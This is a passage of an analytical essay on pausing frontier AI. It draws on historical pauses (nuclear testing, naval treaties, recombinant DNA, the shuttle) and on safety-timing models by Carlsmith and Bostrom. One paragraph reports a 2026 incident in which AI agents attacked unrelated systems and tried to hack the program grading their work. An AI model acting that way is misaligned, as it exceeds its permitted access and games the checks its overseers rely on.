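Prohibition looks more like an AI ban. The United States outlawed alcoholic drinks in 1920 and legalised them in 1933. In the meantime, American industry became much more efficient and other countries kept producing alcohol, so legal producers might have been able to adopt 13 years of improvements at once. Heninger couldn't find comparable prices from before and after Prohibition, so he looked at consumption, which was lower afterwards. This is poor evidence about costs, because consumption also depends on incomes, taxes and habits, and the ban ended during the Great Depression. Brewing and distilling were also old industries, with less room for dramatic improvement.

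Heninger's last example is nuclear power. US plants were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates think looser rules could cut construction costs about tenfold. If the old trend had continued, plants would now be a million times cheaper, and Heninger points out that nobody expects a fall that large.

That trend comes from only four years of data, and Heninger doubts it would have lasted. One reader replied that material costs rule out such a fall anyway, but that engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. The reader expected slow growth while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, followed by some catch-up. Nobody has lifted the rules, so the example shows only what people expect to happen.

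### What the search could have missed

Heninger searched for jumps rather than first listing every technology that an outside force had stopped and later allowed to resume and then counting how many of them jumped. Most of his several hundred graphs probably contain no such pause, so they provide little evidence about what follows one.

A pause is a fair test only if something outside the technology causes it, the restriction later ends more or less completely, and an important input improves a great deal in between. Of the cases Heninger describes, only the land speed record comes close to meeting all three conditions, and it did show a partial jump. It is therefore too strong to say that other technologies did not leap ahead after a pause. Even a few clean cases without a jump would be weak evidence. If half of all such pauses ended in a jump, there would still be a one in eight chance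 of seeing no jump in three cases.

There could also be real examples that the data don't show. A six-month pause would barely show up in yearly figures. Military technologies, which governments have the most reason to limit by treaty, may not appear in databases of costs and prices. One reader suggested looking at what happened when important patents expired and an input suddenly became cheap, which would be a good source of further cases.

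A commenter on AI Impacts' blog suggested that AI could be an exception because its bottleneck may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. In many other technologies, the bottleneck is research on the technology itself, which a pause stops.

Heninger anticipated part of this. Fast cars use almost none of the world's jet engines, so a pause in racing doesn't slow engine development. AI companies are among the largest buyers of the chips they depend on, so a pause in AI would slow chip progress, though probably not by much unless investment collapsed. Because the effect would probably be small, AI is closer in this respect to the land speed record than to nuclear power.

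Heninger's other explanation is that a ban destroys hype. Investors expect the ban to last and move their money elsewhere, students choose other fields, and experienced staff leave. He thinks money might return quickly after a ban, but that rehiring would take longer. These losses would weaken a jump after a long pause but would matter less after a short one, especially if companies can keep their researchers busy with existing models.

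### Warships after the naval treaties

After Heninger published his search, a reader proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as a counterexample. The Washington treaty of 1922 almost stopped countries from building battleships and limited the size and guns of the few they did build. The US Navy commissioned no new battleship between 1923 and 1941. The treaties lapsed at the end of 1936, and the United States then built ten battleships and a huge fleet of aircraft carriers.

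Heninger found figures for the total tonnage of many navies between 1865 and 2011. They seemed to show an overhang for the US Navy and possibly for Italy's, but not for the other great powers. US tonnage rose from about 2 million in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945.

A naval-history blogger known as Bean persuaded Heninger not to trust these figures. They mixed warships with support ships and active ships with reserves, and some seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger concluded that no data set for the period was accurate to within a factor of two.

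The US Navy entered the war with seven fleet carriers, and the reader counted 27 more by 1945, but the timing of this growth doesn't fit an overhang. If the treaties had been holding back accumulated progress, the surge should have started in 1937, but most of it came after the United States went to war in December 1941. Bean argued that the country would have built a great many ships in any war with Japan, and that without the war it wouldn't have had more than 30 fleet carriers in 1945, with or without the treaties. For most of the treaty years, the US Navy also had fewer carriers than the treaties allowed, so the carrier limit wasn't what held it back.

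The reader's better argument was that aircraft improved enormously while navies were building few ships, which does resemble chips improving during a ban on training. But the treaties didn't stop navies from putting new planes on the carriers they already had, so most of the improvement came into use gradually. Countries also found ways to build better ships within the weight limits, just as developers could use better methods to build better models under a fixed cap on training compute.

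Construction time also limits how suddenly a navy can jump ahead. The first new US battleship entered service more than four years after the treaties lapsed. AI developers could move faster, since their chips would already be installed.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The 1958–1961 pause in nuclear testing is a much stronger counterexample. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), President Dwight Eisenhower announced a moratorium from 31 October 1958 on the understanding that the Soviet Union would also stop. There was no treaty or inspection. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ended the pause on 31 August 1961, and Soviet testing resumed the next day.

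The table combines the American record with the official Russian counts reproduced by the Nuclear Weapon Archive. It leaves out joint tests with Britain.

| Year | Soviet tests | US tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 16 | 32 |
| 1958 | 34 | 77 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 59 | 10 |
| 1962 | 79 | 96 |
| 1963 | 0 | 43 |
| 1964 | 9 | 45 |
| 1965 | 14 | 38 |

At its 1958 rate, the Soviet Union would have carried out about 96 tests during the 34 months of the moratorium. In the next 16 months it carried out 138, about three times the 1958 rate, and so made up nearly all of the missing tests. By coincidence, this closely matches the earlier example of a pause with catch-up at three times the normal rate.

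Whether the burst of Soviet tests after the moratorium made up for lost testing depends on how many tests there would have been without the pause. Soviet testing had roughly doubled in each of the two years before the moratorium, and if that growth would have continued, the burst recovered only a small part of what the pause prevented. The burst more than made up the loss if testing would have stayed at its average for 1957 and 1958.

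The tests were also much larger. Norris and Cochran, in *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, attribute 77% of the explosive energy of all Soviet tests to 1961 and 1962. One bomb, tested on 30 October 1961, released the equivalent of about 50 million tons of TNT (50 megatons), the largest explosion anyone has set off. The largest Soviet test before the moratorium had released about 3 megatons.

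### Stored designs, rearmament and politics

Some of this was clearly stored-up progress. According to minutes in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, CIA scientist Herbert Scoville told a secret meeting in November 1961 that Soviet designers had worked vigorously since 1958, and that practical preparations for the tests had probably begun in the spring of 1961. He thought the Soviet Union had "tested everything it had" and would need at least six to nine months before it could test anything else. One of its five largest tests followed in August 1962, about nine months later.

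If Scoville was right, the Soviet Union used up nearly three years of stored designs in about two months. The 59 tests of 1961 would then account for about half of the 96 missing tests. Most of the 1962 tests would have come from new work and a renewed arms race.

Not all of the 1961 tests involved new ideas either. In his address to the nation, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), President John F. Kennedy said that more than half of the autumn tests were mainly for developing new weapons. Others checked existing weapons or studied missile defence. Fourteen tests had yields of a megaton or more, compared with 16 in all previous years. Kennedy thought the series alone had not given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, but that it had produced enough data for two or three years of further work. He was explaining why the United States would resume atmospheric testing, so he had a reason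 to emphasise Soviet gains.

According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, the Soviet weapons designer Andrei Sakharov told Khrushchev in July 1961 that new nuclear tests would achieve little technically and would damage international security.

Khrushchev had political reasons to go ahead with the tests. During the Berlin crisis, he defended them as a response to Western threats, according to the summary of the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961). The 50-megaton bomb was partly for show, and the Soviet Union never deployed it. Philip Coyle, a former head of US nuclear testing, told RFE/RL that countries at the time used tests both for research and to demonstrate national power.

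Two later Soviet pauses were not followed by a burst of testing, although designers could presumably have saved up ideas during them too. The Soviet Union stopped testing from December 1962 to March 1964, then carried out only 9 tests in 1964 and 14 in 1965. By then a treaty had banned all but underground tests. It stopped again in August 1985, and after a year without tests it carried out 23 in 1987 and 16 in 1988, compared with 27 in 1984. Saved-up designs seem to lead to a burst of testing only when a government wants one and no new limit prevents it.

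The 1958 moratorium affected the United States differently. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told Kennedy in November 1961 that the weapons laboratories had taken the data from their 1958 tests about as far as they could. He said that in most areas they could make little more progress without new experiments. Kennedy said that the United States could not keep its best scientists working on experiments that might never happen. This supports Heninger's point about talent, but also shows how a pause can favour a country that secretly plans to end it.

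The United States still had plenty to test. Seaborg's committee reviewed 49 possible atmospheric tests and recommended at least 27. The country carried out 96 tests of all kinds in 1962, partly in reaction to the Soviet tests, and fewer than half as many in 1963.

### How far the record carries over to AI

These cases can show that a jump is possible after a pause but doesn't always happen. They can't establish how likely a jump is, because there are too few of them and each has its own explanation. The cases also use different measures. A count of tests or ships measures effort, and doubling it doesn't double what the weapons can do. The land speed record does measure performance, but only on a single task, whereas the worry about AI is that many abilities might improve together.

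The moratorium deserves the most weight because it has the most in common with some proposals for AI. It banned testing, which is visible, but allowed design work to continue. The countries involved were rivals, they couldn't inspect each other's preparations, and one of them ended the pause without warning. At the November meeting, Seaborg called secret preparation the most worrying thing about a test ban, and nobody there could think of a provision to add to the draft treaty that would prevent it. A ban on training more capable models that still allowed research on methods would also leave room for secret preparation.

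Seaborg's account of the American weapons laboratories suggests a limit on how much progress can build up during a pause. The laboratories' designs stopped improving much once they ran out of new data. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that AI researchers might reach a similar point if they could no longer test methods at full scale. But during a pause they would probably have far more to experiment on than the weapons designers had, including smaller models and all the existing ones.

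Heninger's search is therefore only modest evidence against assuming a jump by default. It is stronger evidence against a jump after a broad halt that ends in stages than after a narrow ban between rivals who keep preparing to restart.

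## What the bought time is supposed to be for

The overhang objection concerns how a slowdown ends, and the other common objection is that people would waste the time it bought. Most people who favour a slowdown want to use the time to make AI safe, but they disagree about how long that would take and whether researchers need ever stronger models to do it.

### A year or two with today's models

Amodei thinks researchers had too little to study in 2023 but have plenty now. He compares work on the alignment risks of the earlier models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

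Amodei's main example of what has changed is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without being asked to, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded its work. It did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet. An extra year or two would let researchers learn from such failures while they still do little damage. Training would continue under his version of pacing, so researchers would keep getting new models, but more slowly.

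In 2023 Belrose argued that a halt would set back safety research. She thought that before GPT-3, alignment researchers had no capable models to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy on internet forums and occasionally ran toy experiments. By her account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which led the theoretical work, later admitted that its efforts had failed. She thought progress came when researchers could try methods such as RLHF on real language models. Many of those methods also made the models more useful, so she doubted that alignment research could flourish while a government held capabilities research back. She also expected officials to require approval for safety experiments, which would slow the experiments down.

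Belrose thought researchers could already align GPT-4 quite well and had little more to learn from it. Amodei, despite reaching a different conclusion, also thinks researchers could learn little from the models of that time. A pause now would leave them with much more to study than they had in 2023, let alone before 2020. Her objection is therefore weak against a one-year halt today, but it gets stronger the longer a halt lasts, as researchers run out of things to learn from the existing models.

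### Many years, or a full stop

The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown of a year or two is far too short to make the risk very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the group that this would take many years. The group doubts that anyone is close to knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run is tiny compared with the slowdown the group thinks is needed.

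The United States can't slow down alone for many years without losing its lead. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months and thinks the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Lifland therefore wants to use the first part of a pause for diplomacy. The United States would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

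MIRI wants a much longer stop. Its researchers have proposed an international agreement, including the United States and China, that Carlsmith describes as aimed purely at halting further progress. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a treaty with no end date. They would use the time to create people smarter than today's geniuses, who could then solve alignment. They think the problem is too hard for people of present intelligence, so they don't want today's researchers to keep trying to align stronger models.

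Carlsmith estimates that enhancing human intelligence and then using it for alignment research would probably take more than a decade. Scientists would have to find and apply a way to enhance intelligence, and the enhanced people would then have to do the research at the speed of a human brain. Software copies of human brains could work much faster and in large numbers. But fewer than 500 people work directly on making them, and Carlsmith thinks the technology is still far off, though AI could speed up its development.

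### Having AI do the research

In his March 2026 essay, Carlsmith proposes that AI do most of the alignment work during a slowdown, because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. His proposal fits the length of slowdown he thinks governments could enforce, which is years rather than decades because algorithmic research is so hard to police.

A slowdown that shut down most AI computing would also stop the researchers' work. Carlsmith would leave them enough chips and capable enough models to continue, and would have regulators check safety before each new level of capability. Researchers would then get stronger models in stages, which partly answers Belrose.

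The plan depends on trusting AI systems to do research meant to make AI trustworthy. Carlsmith considers this the best bet because he thinks it plausible enough that people can make such systems safe. Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI this way "nebulous".

International approval of new models is another weak point. Inspectors would need to see a developer's technical secrets, and inspectors from a rival country might pass them to their own side. A treaty that stopped everyone would avoid this problem, but Carlsmith considers the lack of any route to further development a serious flaw, partly because he doubts any ban would last permanently. He also thinks never building superintelligence would be a mistake.

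### When another year pays for itself

Even a perfectly enforced slowdown does harm if it delays a superintelligence that would cure diseases and prevent other disasters. Carlsmith estimates this harm in two ways. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so a year's delay lowers present people's chance of living to benefit by roughly 0.75 percentage points. For civilisation as a whole, he assumes a 10% chance per century of an existential catastrophe that doesn't involve AI, or about 0.1% a year. By these estimates, a year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by roughly 0.1 to 1 percentage point.

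To see where the test comes from, let p be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if developers launch it now, p′ the chance if they launch it a year later, and m the chance of dying in between from something else. Waiting improves the odds of a good outcome if

(1 − m)(1 − p′) > 1 − p.

The risk therefore has to fall by about m × (1 − p). With m at 0.75%, that is about 0.6 percentage points if the risk starts at 20%, and 0.4 points if it starts at 50%. The required fall is smaller when the risk is high because fewer people would have survived an immediate launch to enjoy its benefits.

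Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily meet this test for several years, starting from a moderately high risk. But the test also counts against advocates of a slowdown who would wait for a formal proof of safety. Once the risk is down to 1%, another year has to remove about three quarters of it to be worth the deaths. The danger of waiting may also change, since existing AI could increase it by making biological attacks easier or reduce it by improving medicine.

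Catch-up makes a pause easier to justify on this test, because m depends on the net delay. In the earlier example, a two-year pause leads to only one year of extra deaths among people alive today if superintelligence was 1.5 years away. If it was three years away, the pause leads to no extra deaths, and it is worthwhile as long as researchers learn more from two years without stronger models, followed by a year of very fast progress, than they would from three ordinary years.

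### Bostrom's case for modest delays

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People have about 40 years left to live on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives people more expected years of life unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97%.

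Waiting is also an option, and safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a constant percentage each year, from p₀ at the start to p₀e^(−rt) after t years. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

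or no wait at all if the formula gives a negative number. It gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% | Best wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

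When the risk starts at 50%, waiting isn't worthwhile if research lowers it by only 1% a year, because too many people die during the wait for too little extra safety. If research removes 90% of the risk each year, a wait of less than two years is enough. The longest waits come at rates between these two. This is why Bostrom emphasises how fast the risk falls more than how high it is. If the risk falls by 50% a year, raising the starting risk from 20% to 80% adds only two years to the best wait. The starting risk matters much more when progress is slower, as the 10% row shows.

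His more elaborate models also mostly support modest delays, ideally a short pause after AGI exists but before it is fully deployed. The best launch date also depends on the person. Someone old or seriously ill is less likely to survive a delay, so they should want an earlier launch than someone young and healthy.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Carlsmith thinks the death rate of 2.5% a year is too high. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly, so that people live another 40 years on average. But most deaths come in old age, and only about 0.75% of people will die in the coming year. Carlsmith hasn't fully worked out why the two estimates differ. With the lower rate in the formula, a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting 20 years instead of nine, and a 20% risk justifies waiting 11 years instead of eight months. These waits are somewhat too long, because the death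 rate of people alive today will rise as they age. For a delay of a few years, though, 0.75% is much more accurate than 2.5%, and it considerably weakens the case for hurrying.

The choice to count only living people matters even more. Carlsmith calls ignoring future people in this context "a morally glaring omission." The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes the same complaint and adds that the calculation doesn't reflect what living people want either. He expects most people would turn down a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

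In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he had planned to cover future generations but left them out because the paper was getting too long. One reader there worried that people would quote the surgery comparison in favour of acceleration and forget the assumptions behind it. Bostrom replied that he considered a focus on existing people only one part of a more plausible view, not the correct stance overall. He told another critic that voters and governments usually consider even fewer people, since they care relatively little about foreigners. Although this describes politics fairly, it is a weak justification for leaving future people out.

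The answer also depends on who decides. By Carlsmith's figures, someone who cares only about living to see the benefits needs a cut in risk 7.5 times as large to justify each year of waiting as someone who cares only about civilisation's survival. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly concludes that selfish developers should be willing to take larger gambles than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk.

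### The missing measurement

Both calculations depend on how fast safety research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. Gan shows how much this rate matters. In the paper's scenario, a regulator promises to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to let no milestone arrive more than a year late. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If the laboratory used all its chips for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling would take about 17 months.

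Development can take up to 30 months in this scenario, which is 18 at full speed plus the year of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. If it is a tenth as productive, the same protection takes about 14 years. Amodei's year or two and the AI Futures Project's many years both fit within this range. The scenario's productivity figure comes from the AI Futures Project's judgements about risk. Amodei claims that today's models make safety research more productive, which Gan regards as a reason for optimism but not something a regulator can rely on.

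It takes much less to justify one more year than to make the risk very small. Suppose safety research is only a hundredth as productive as in Gan's scenario. Devoting every chip to it for a year would still cut a 75% risk by about one percentage point, which passes Carlsmith's test if existing models do no serious harm in the meantime. So Amodei can be right that an extra year or two is worth having even if Lifland is right that it won't be nearly enough.

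The calculation also assumes that lessons from today's models apply to much stronger ones. If they mostly don't, as Belrose would expect after a long halt, research during a pause provides less protection.

### Security, law and public debate

Some uses of the time don't depend on new models, so Belrose's objection doesn't apply to them. Christiano, for example, wants the laboratories to secure their research secrets and model weights before they make further algorithmic progress. Governments could also prepare for dangers besides misaligned AI. Carlsmith mentions biological attacks, AI-powered authoritarianism and widespread social disruption, and thinks extra time might help countries preserve their checks and balances. But he warns that a slowdown could make that harder if it gave one government or international project control over advanced AI.

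Lawmakers would need time to set up a system for approving models. Carlsmith wants developers to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, with a neutral third party deciding whether they can proceed. That is far more than governments now require. Some of the coordination Amodei proposes among companies would need government support to be legal. He also thinks the public should have a say in how AI is used, and that a slowdown would give people more time to debate it.

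These efforts can fail too. Bostrom warns that badly designed rules could produce "safety theater", with companies filling in forms instead of reducing risks. If a pause came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it mattered. Similarly, a laboratory can publish a lot of safety research without making its next model safer.

### What the laboratories would gain

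A slowdown could also help AI companies make money. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) believes that real concern about safety motivates the calls for pacing, though he rejects the predictions of catastrophe behind them. But he also thinks that models are improving so fast that they create several business problems for the companies. He calls these problems "overhangs", though he doesn't mean stored computing power. The first is a "capability overhang", which slower progress would give the companies time to reduce.

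Thompson had argued that OpenAI and Anthropic could earn high profits by building their models together with the software that connects a model to tools and lets it work as an agent. He is now less sure, partly because he built such software himself and partly because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told him that Microsoft's version works with many companies' models. If customers can easily switch models, a laboratory has less power to charge high prices. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also suggests that a costly race to build the most capable model may not be the best way to sell AI.

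A company that slows down for commercial reasons might still use the time well. Its motive might even make the slowdown last longer, because managers would be in less of a hurry to end it. But the company could spend most of the time improving its products and still truthfully say that it had slowed down.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is harsher. He thinks Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be aligned, and points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The listing is only weak evidence about how Anthropic would use extra time, since a company can sell shares and do serious safety research at the same time. Karpf's criticism of outside monitoring is stronger. Amodei compares the evaluators he wants inside AI companies to banking supervisors, but banking supervisors can rely on the threat of serious government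 penalties. Without such penalties, evaluators could report that a company was wasting its extra time but couldn't make it stop.

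## Whether pauses in other technologies made them safer

Land speed records and nuclear tests show how quickly a technology can advance after a pause, but not whether anyone used the pause to make it safer. Better evidence comes from four technologies that people paused after an accident or for fear of one: recombinant DNA, research that makes viruses more dangerous, the space shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX. NASA grounded the shuttle twice, so there were five pauses in all. They lasted from seven months to just over three years, similar to the six months proposed in the 2023 open letter and the two-year pause in the earlier examples.

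### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 biologists began joining DNA from different organisms. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and spread disease, although nobody had yet fallen ill. In April 1974 a US National Academy of Sciences committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg recommended a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, according to *Asilomar Conference*. The committee also recommended an international conference, and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US medical research, to draft safety guidelines. Biologists could still use the technique for less worrying work, so the moratorium was narrower than the ban on all recombinant DNA experiments that AI Impacts describes.

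The committee published its request as a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The letter had no legal force and many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium was to last until an international conference had assessed the hazards and scientists had worked out how to contain them. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They sorted experiments by risk and assigned stricter laboratory containment to the riskier ones, while some experiments remained off limits (California Curated, *The 1975 Asilomar Conference, Where Scientists Decided to Police Genetic Engineering*). The conference led to NIH guidelines in 1976 (Embryo Project Encyclopedia).

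The scientists could finish this work in seven months because they only had to agree on precautions that would be adequate if the new organisms turned out to be dangerous, without finding out how dangerous they were. Microbiologists already knew a lot about containing germs, and the scientists could also use weakened bacteria that would probably die outside the laboratory.

It is harder to say whether the pause prevented any harm. California Curated's verdict is "It worked", and the feared epidemics never came. But there hadn't been any before the moratorium either, and regulators later relaxed many of the rules as the experiments came to seem less dangerous. The safety record would be much the same if the technique had never posed a serious threat. The pause clearly did produce rules that laboratories followed, and it didn't scare off investors. Stanford University filed for a patent on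 the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the biotechnology company Genentech was in business by 1976.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily or causing worse disease. Two groups of scientists drew attention to it in 2012 by making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. That led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. In 2014, several US government laboratories had safety lapses, including one that may have exposed as many as 75 workers to anthrax. These lapses didn't involve gain-of-function experiments, but they made the government reconsider which research was worth the risk.

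On 17 October 2014, the US government stopped funding projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* said the government would use the pause to assess risks and benefits and then develop a framework for funding decisions. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote a long risk assessment, and in 2016 the government's biosecurity advisers concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight.

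The pause lasted 38 months, until the NIH resumed funding on 19 December 2017, the same day the US health department published its framework. According to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017), the framework was a condition for lifting the pause. It required independent experts to review the safety, benefits and ethics of any proposal to create or use an especially dangerous enhanced pathogen before the department considered it. Some experts who welcomed the framework said it left important questions open, such as how to publish results responsibly (CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*).

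The department reviewed only four projects during the framework's existence, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, and two dated from before the pause. Very few experiments may have been dangerous enough to qualify, as the advisers' conclusion would suggest, or scientists and officials may have avoided the reviews by describing experiments as something else. Mind Matters' *U.S. Moratorium(ish) on Gain-of-Function Research* (2021) offers weak evidence for the second explanation. It quotes an unnamed official, originally interviewed for *Vanity Fair*, who said that since the moratorium everyone had "gone wink-wink and just done gain-of-function research anyway".

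The definition was contentious during the pause too. An informal NIH committee advised on which projects the pause covered. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, criticises the committee for allowing work on hybrid coronaviruses in Wuhan. Some of these viruses later proved more harmful in mice with some human genes. The case shows how much a pause can depend on who interprets its rules, though it isn't evidence that the experiments had anything to do with COVID-19.

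The pause stopped some risky work. The two older projects, for example, spent their money on other research in the meantime. But its main lasting result was a review procedure, and nobody has measured whether that procedure made research safer.

### The shuttle after Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident said the faulty joint "must be changed". It wanted NASA to test the new design under realistic conditions, with outside experts overseeing the work.

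NASA grounded the shuttle fleet for 32 months and made more than 200 changes, according to its *35 Years Ago*. The rocket motor's new joint had a third O-ring, a heater, and a latch to limit how far its parts could move. NASA planned six full-scale test firings of the motor before the next flight, according to *Implementation of the Recommendations*, its 1987 progress report. An independent panel reviewed the design, and both the panel and a new safety office reported directly to the head of NASA. By October 1987, NASA had addressed or was addressing all 39 of the commission's recommendations, according to *Space Shuttle Accident* (1987) by GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

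When Discovery flew in September 1988, the redesigned joints worked, and no later flight was lost to the same fault. But on the next flight, debris badly damaged Atlantis's heat shield and knocked off a tile. NASASpaceflight (2018) reports that a steel plate under the missing tile probably saved the ship and its crew, but debris damage later destroyed another shuttle, Columbia.

NASA's management reforms didn't last as well as the new joint. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that managers had gradually undone many of them. Staff cuts weakened NASA's oversight of contractors, and the pressure to launch on schedule returned. Insulating foam kept falling off the shuttle's fuel tank, but NASA came to treat this as routine maintenance because the shuttles kept returning safely. After a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers twice postponed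 the deadline for addressing the foam loss, the second time until after Columbia's next flight.

In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), NASA engineer Teri Hamlin used what the agency had learned over 30 years to estimate how dangerous the earlier shuttle flights had been. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, the last of which ended in the Challenger accident. It fell significantly only after the accidents had exposed its main causes. According to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), this analysis found that the post-Challenger redesign cut the risk of losing a crew by about 40%.

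In the late 1990s, NASA changed how it applied the foam to stop using Freon. More debris began to hit the shuttle, and the risk rose by about 80%. That increase and the earlier 40% reduction alone would have left the shuttle 8% more dangerous than before the Challenger accident (0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08), although NASA had made other improvements in between.

### The shuttle after Columbia

Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a 1.67-pound piece of foam had made a hole in its left wing. The accident board issued 29 recommendations and wanted 15 of them carried out before another shuttle flew. NASA spent almost 30 months and $1.4 billion preparing for the next launch, according to *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*.

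In June 2005 an outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group (2005), judged that NASA had carried out 12 of the 15 recommendations. NASA had removed the foam ramp whose debris hit Columbia and added heaters, cameras and a boom for inspecting the wings in orbit. But it had not eliminated falling debris, made the shuttle sufficiently resistant to it, or found a fully satisfactory way to repair the heat shield in space. The panel wrote that the fuel tank "will always shed debris", perhaps in pieces large enough to do serious damage. The panel could not stop the launch, because that decision belonged to NASA.

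Discovery took off on 26 July 2005. About two minutes later, a piece of foam weighing roughly a pound came off another part of the tank, a long ramp that shielded cables and pipes from the airflow. It missed the shuttle, but Schwartz, Revkin and Wald (2005, *For NASA, Misjudgments Led to Latest Shuttle Woes*) report that it could have caused another catastrophe if it had come off a minute earlier. Some foam also fell from near where the piece that doomed Columbia had come off. Managers grounded the fleet again the next day (Harwood, 2005, *Foam loss grounds shuttle fleet again*).

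Engineers had considered removing the ramp and had run wind-tunnel tests to see how air would flow around the tank without it. But nobody had tested the ramp's foam at the speeds, pressures and vibrations of a launch. As far as NASA knew, the ramp hadn't shed any foam since 1983, so managers decided it was safer to leave it in place. Workers had replaced the front ten feet of the ramp using an improved spraying process, but according to NASA's *External Tank Tiger Team Interim Report* (2005), the foam that broke off came from a part they hadn't replaced. The investigators also found that workers had accidentally damaged the tank, and that the areas where they had done the most work needed the most repairs.

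The shuttle programme's manager, Wayne Hale, admitted that NASA had wrongly thought it "understood the mechanism for foam loss" (*NASA's PAL Ramp Foam Problem a Lesson in Failure, Shuttle Chief Says*). Engineers then found small cracks in the ramp of another tank, and NASA decided to fly without the ramps. The next shuttle took off in July 2006, almost a year after Discovery's flight.

In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005), seven members of the Task Group blamed poor management for much of the trouble. They wrote that NASA committed to an early launch date before it understood the problem. Teams then rejected solutions that would take too long, even though the launch was repeatedly delayed. The seven often heard people say, "If only we'd known we were down for two years". Some teams built hardware and computer models before anyone had written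 down what they needed to do. The seven wrote that after two and a half years it was "not clear what has been accomplished".

The pause after the Columbia accident made the space shuttle safer by some measures. On the first flight after it, Discovery came through launch with about 25 nicks and dents, compared with the usual 145, and Benjamin and colleagues report that the post-Columbia changes cut the risk of losing a crew by about 35%. The shuttle's 22 remaining flights all returned safely, but that is weak evidence of improvement, because at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, there was about a two in three chance that the next 22 would be safe.

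### The Boeing 737 MAX

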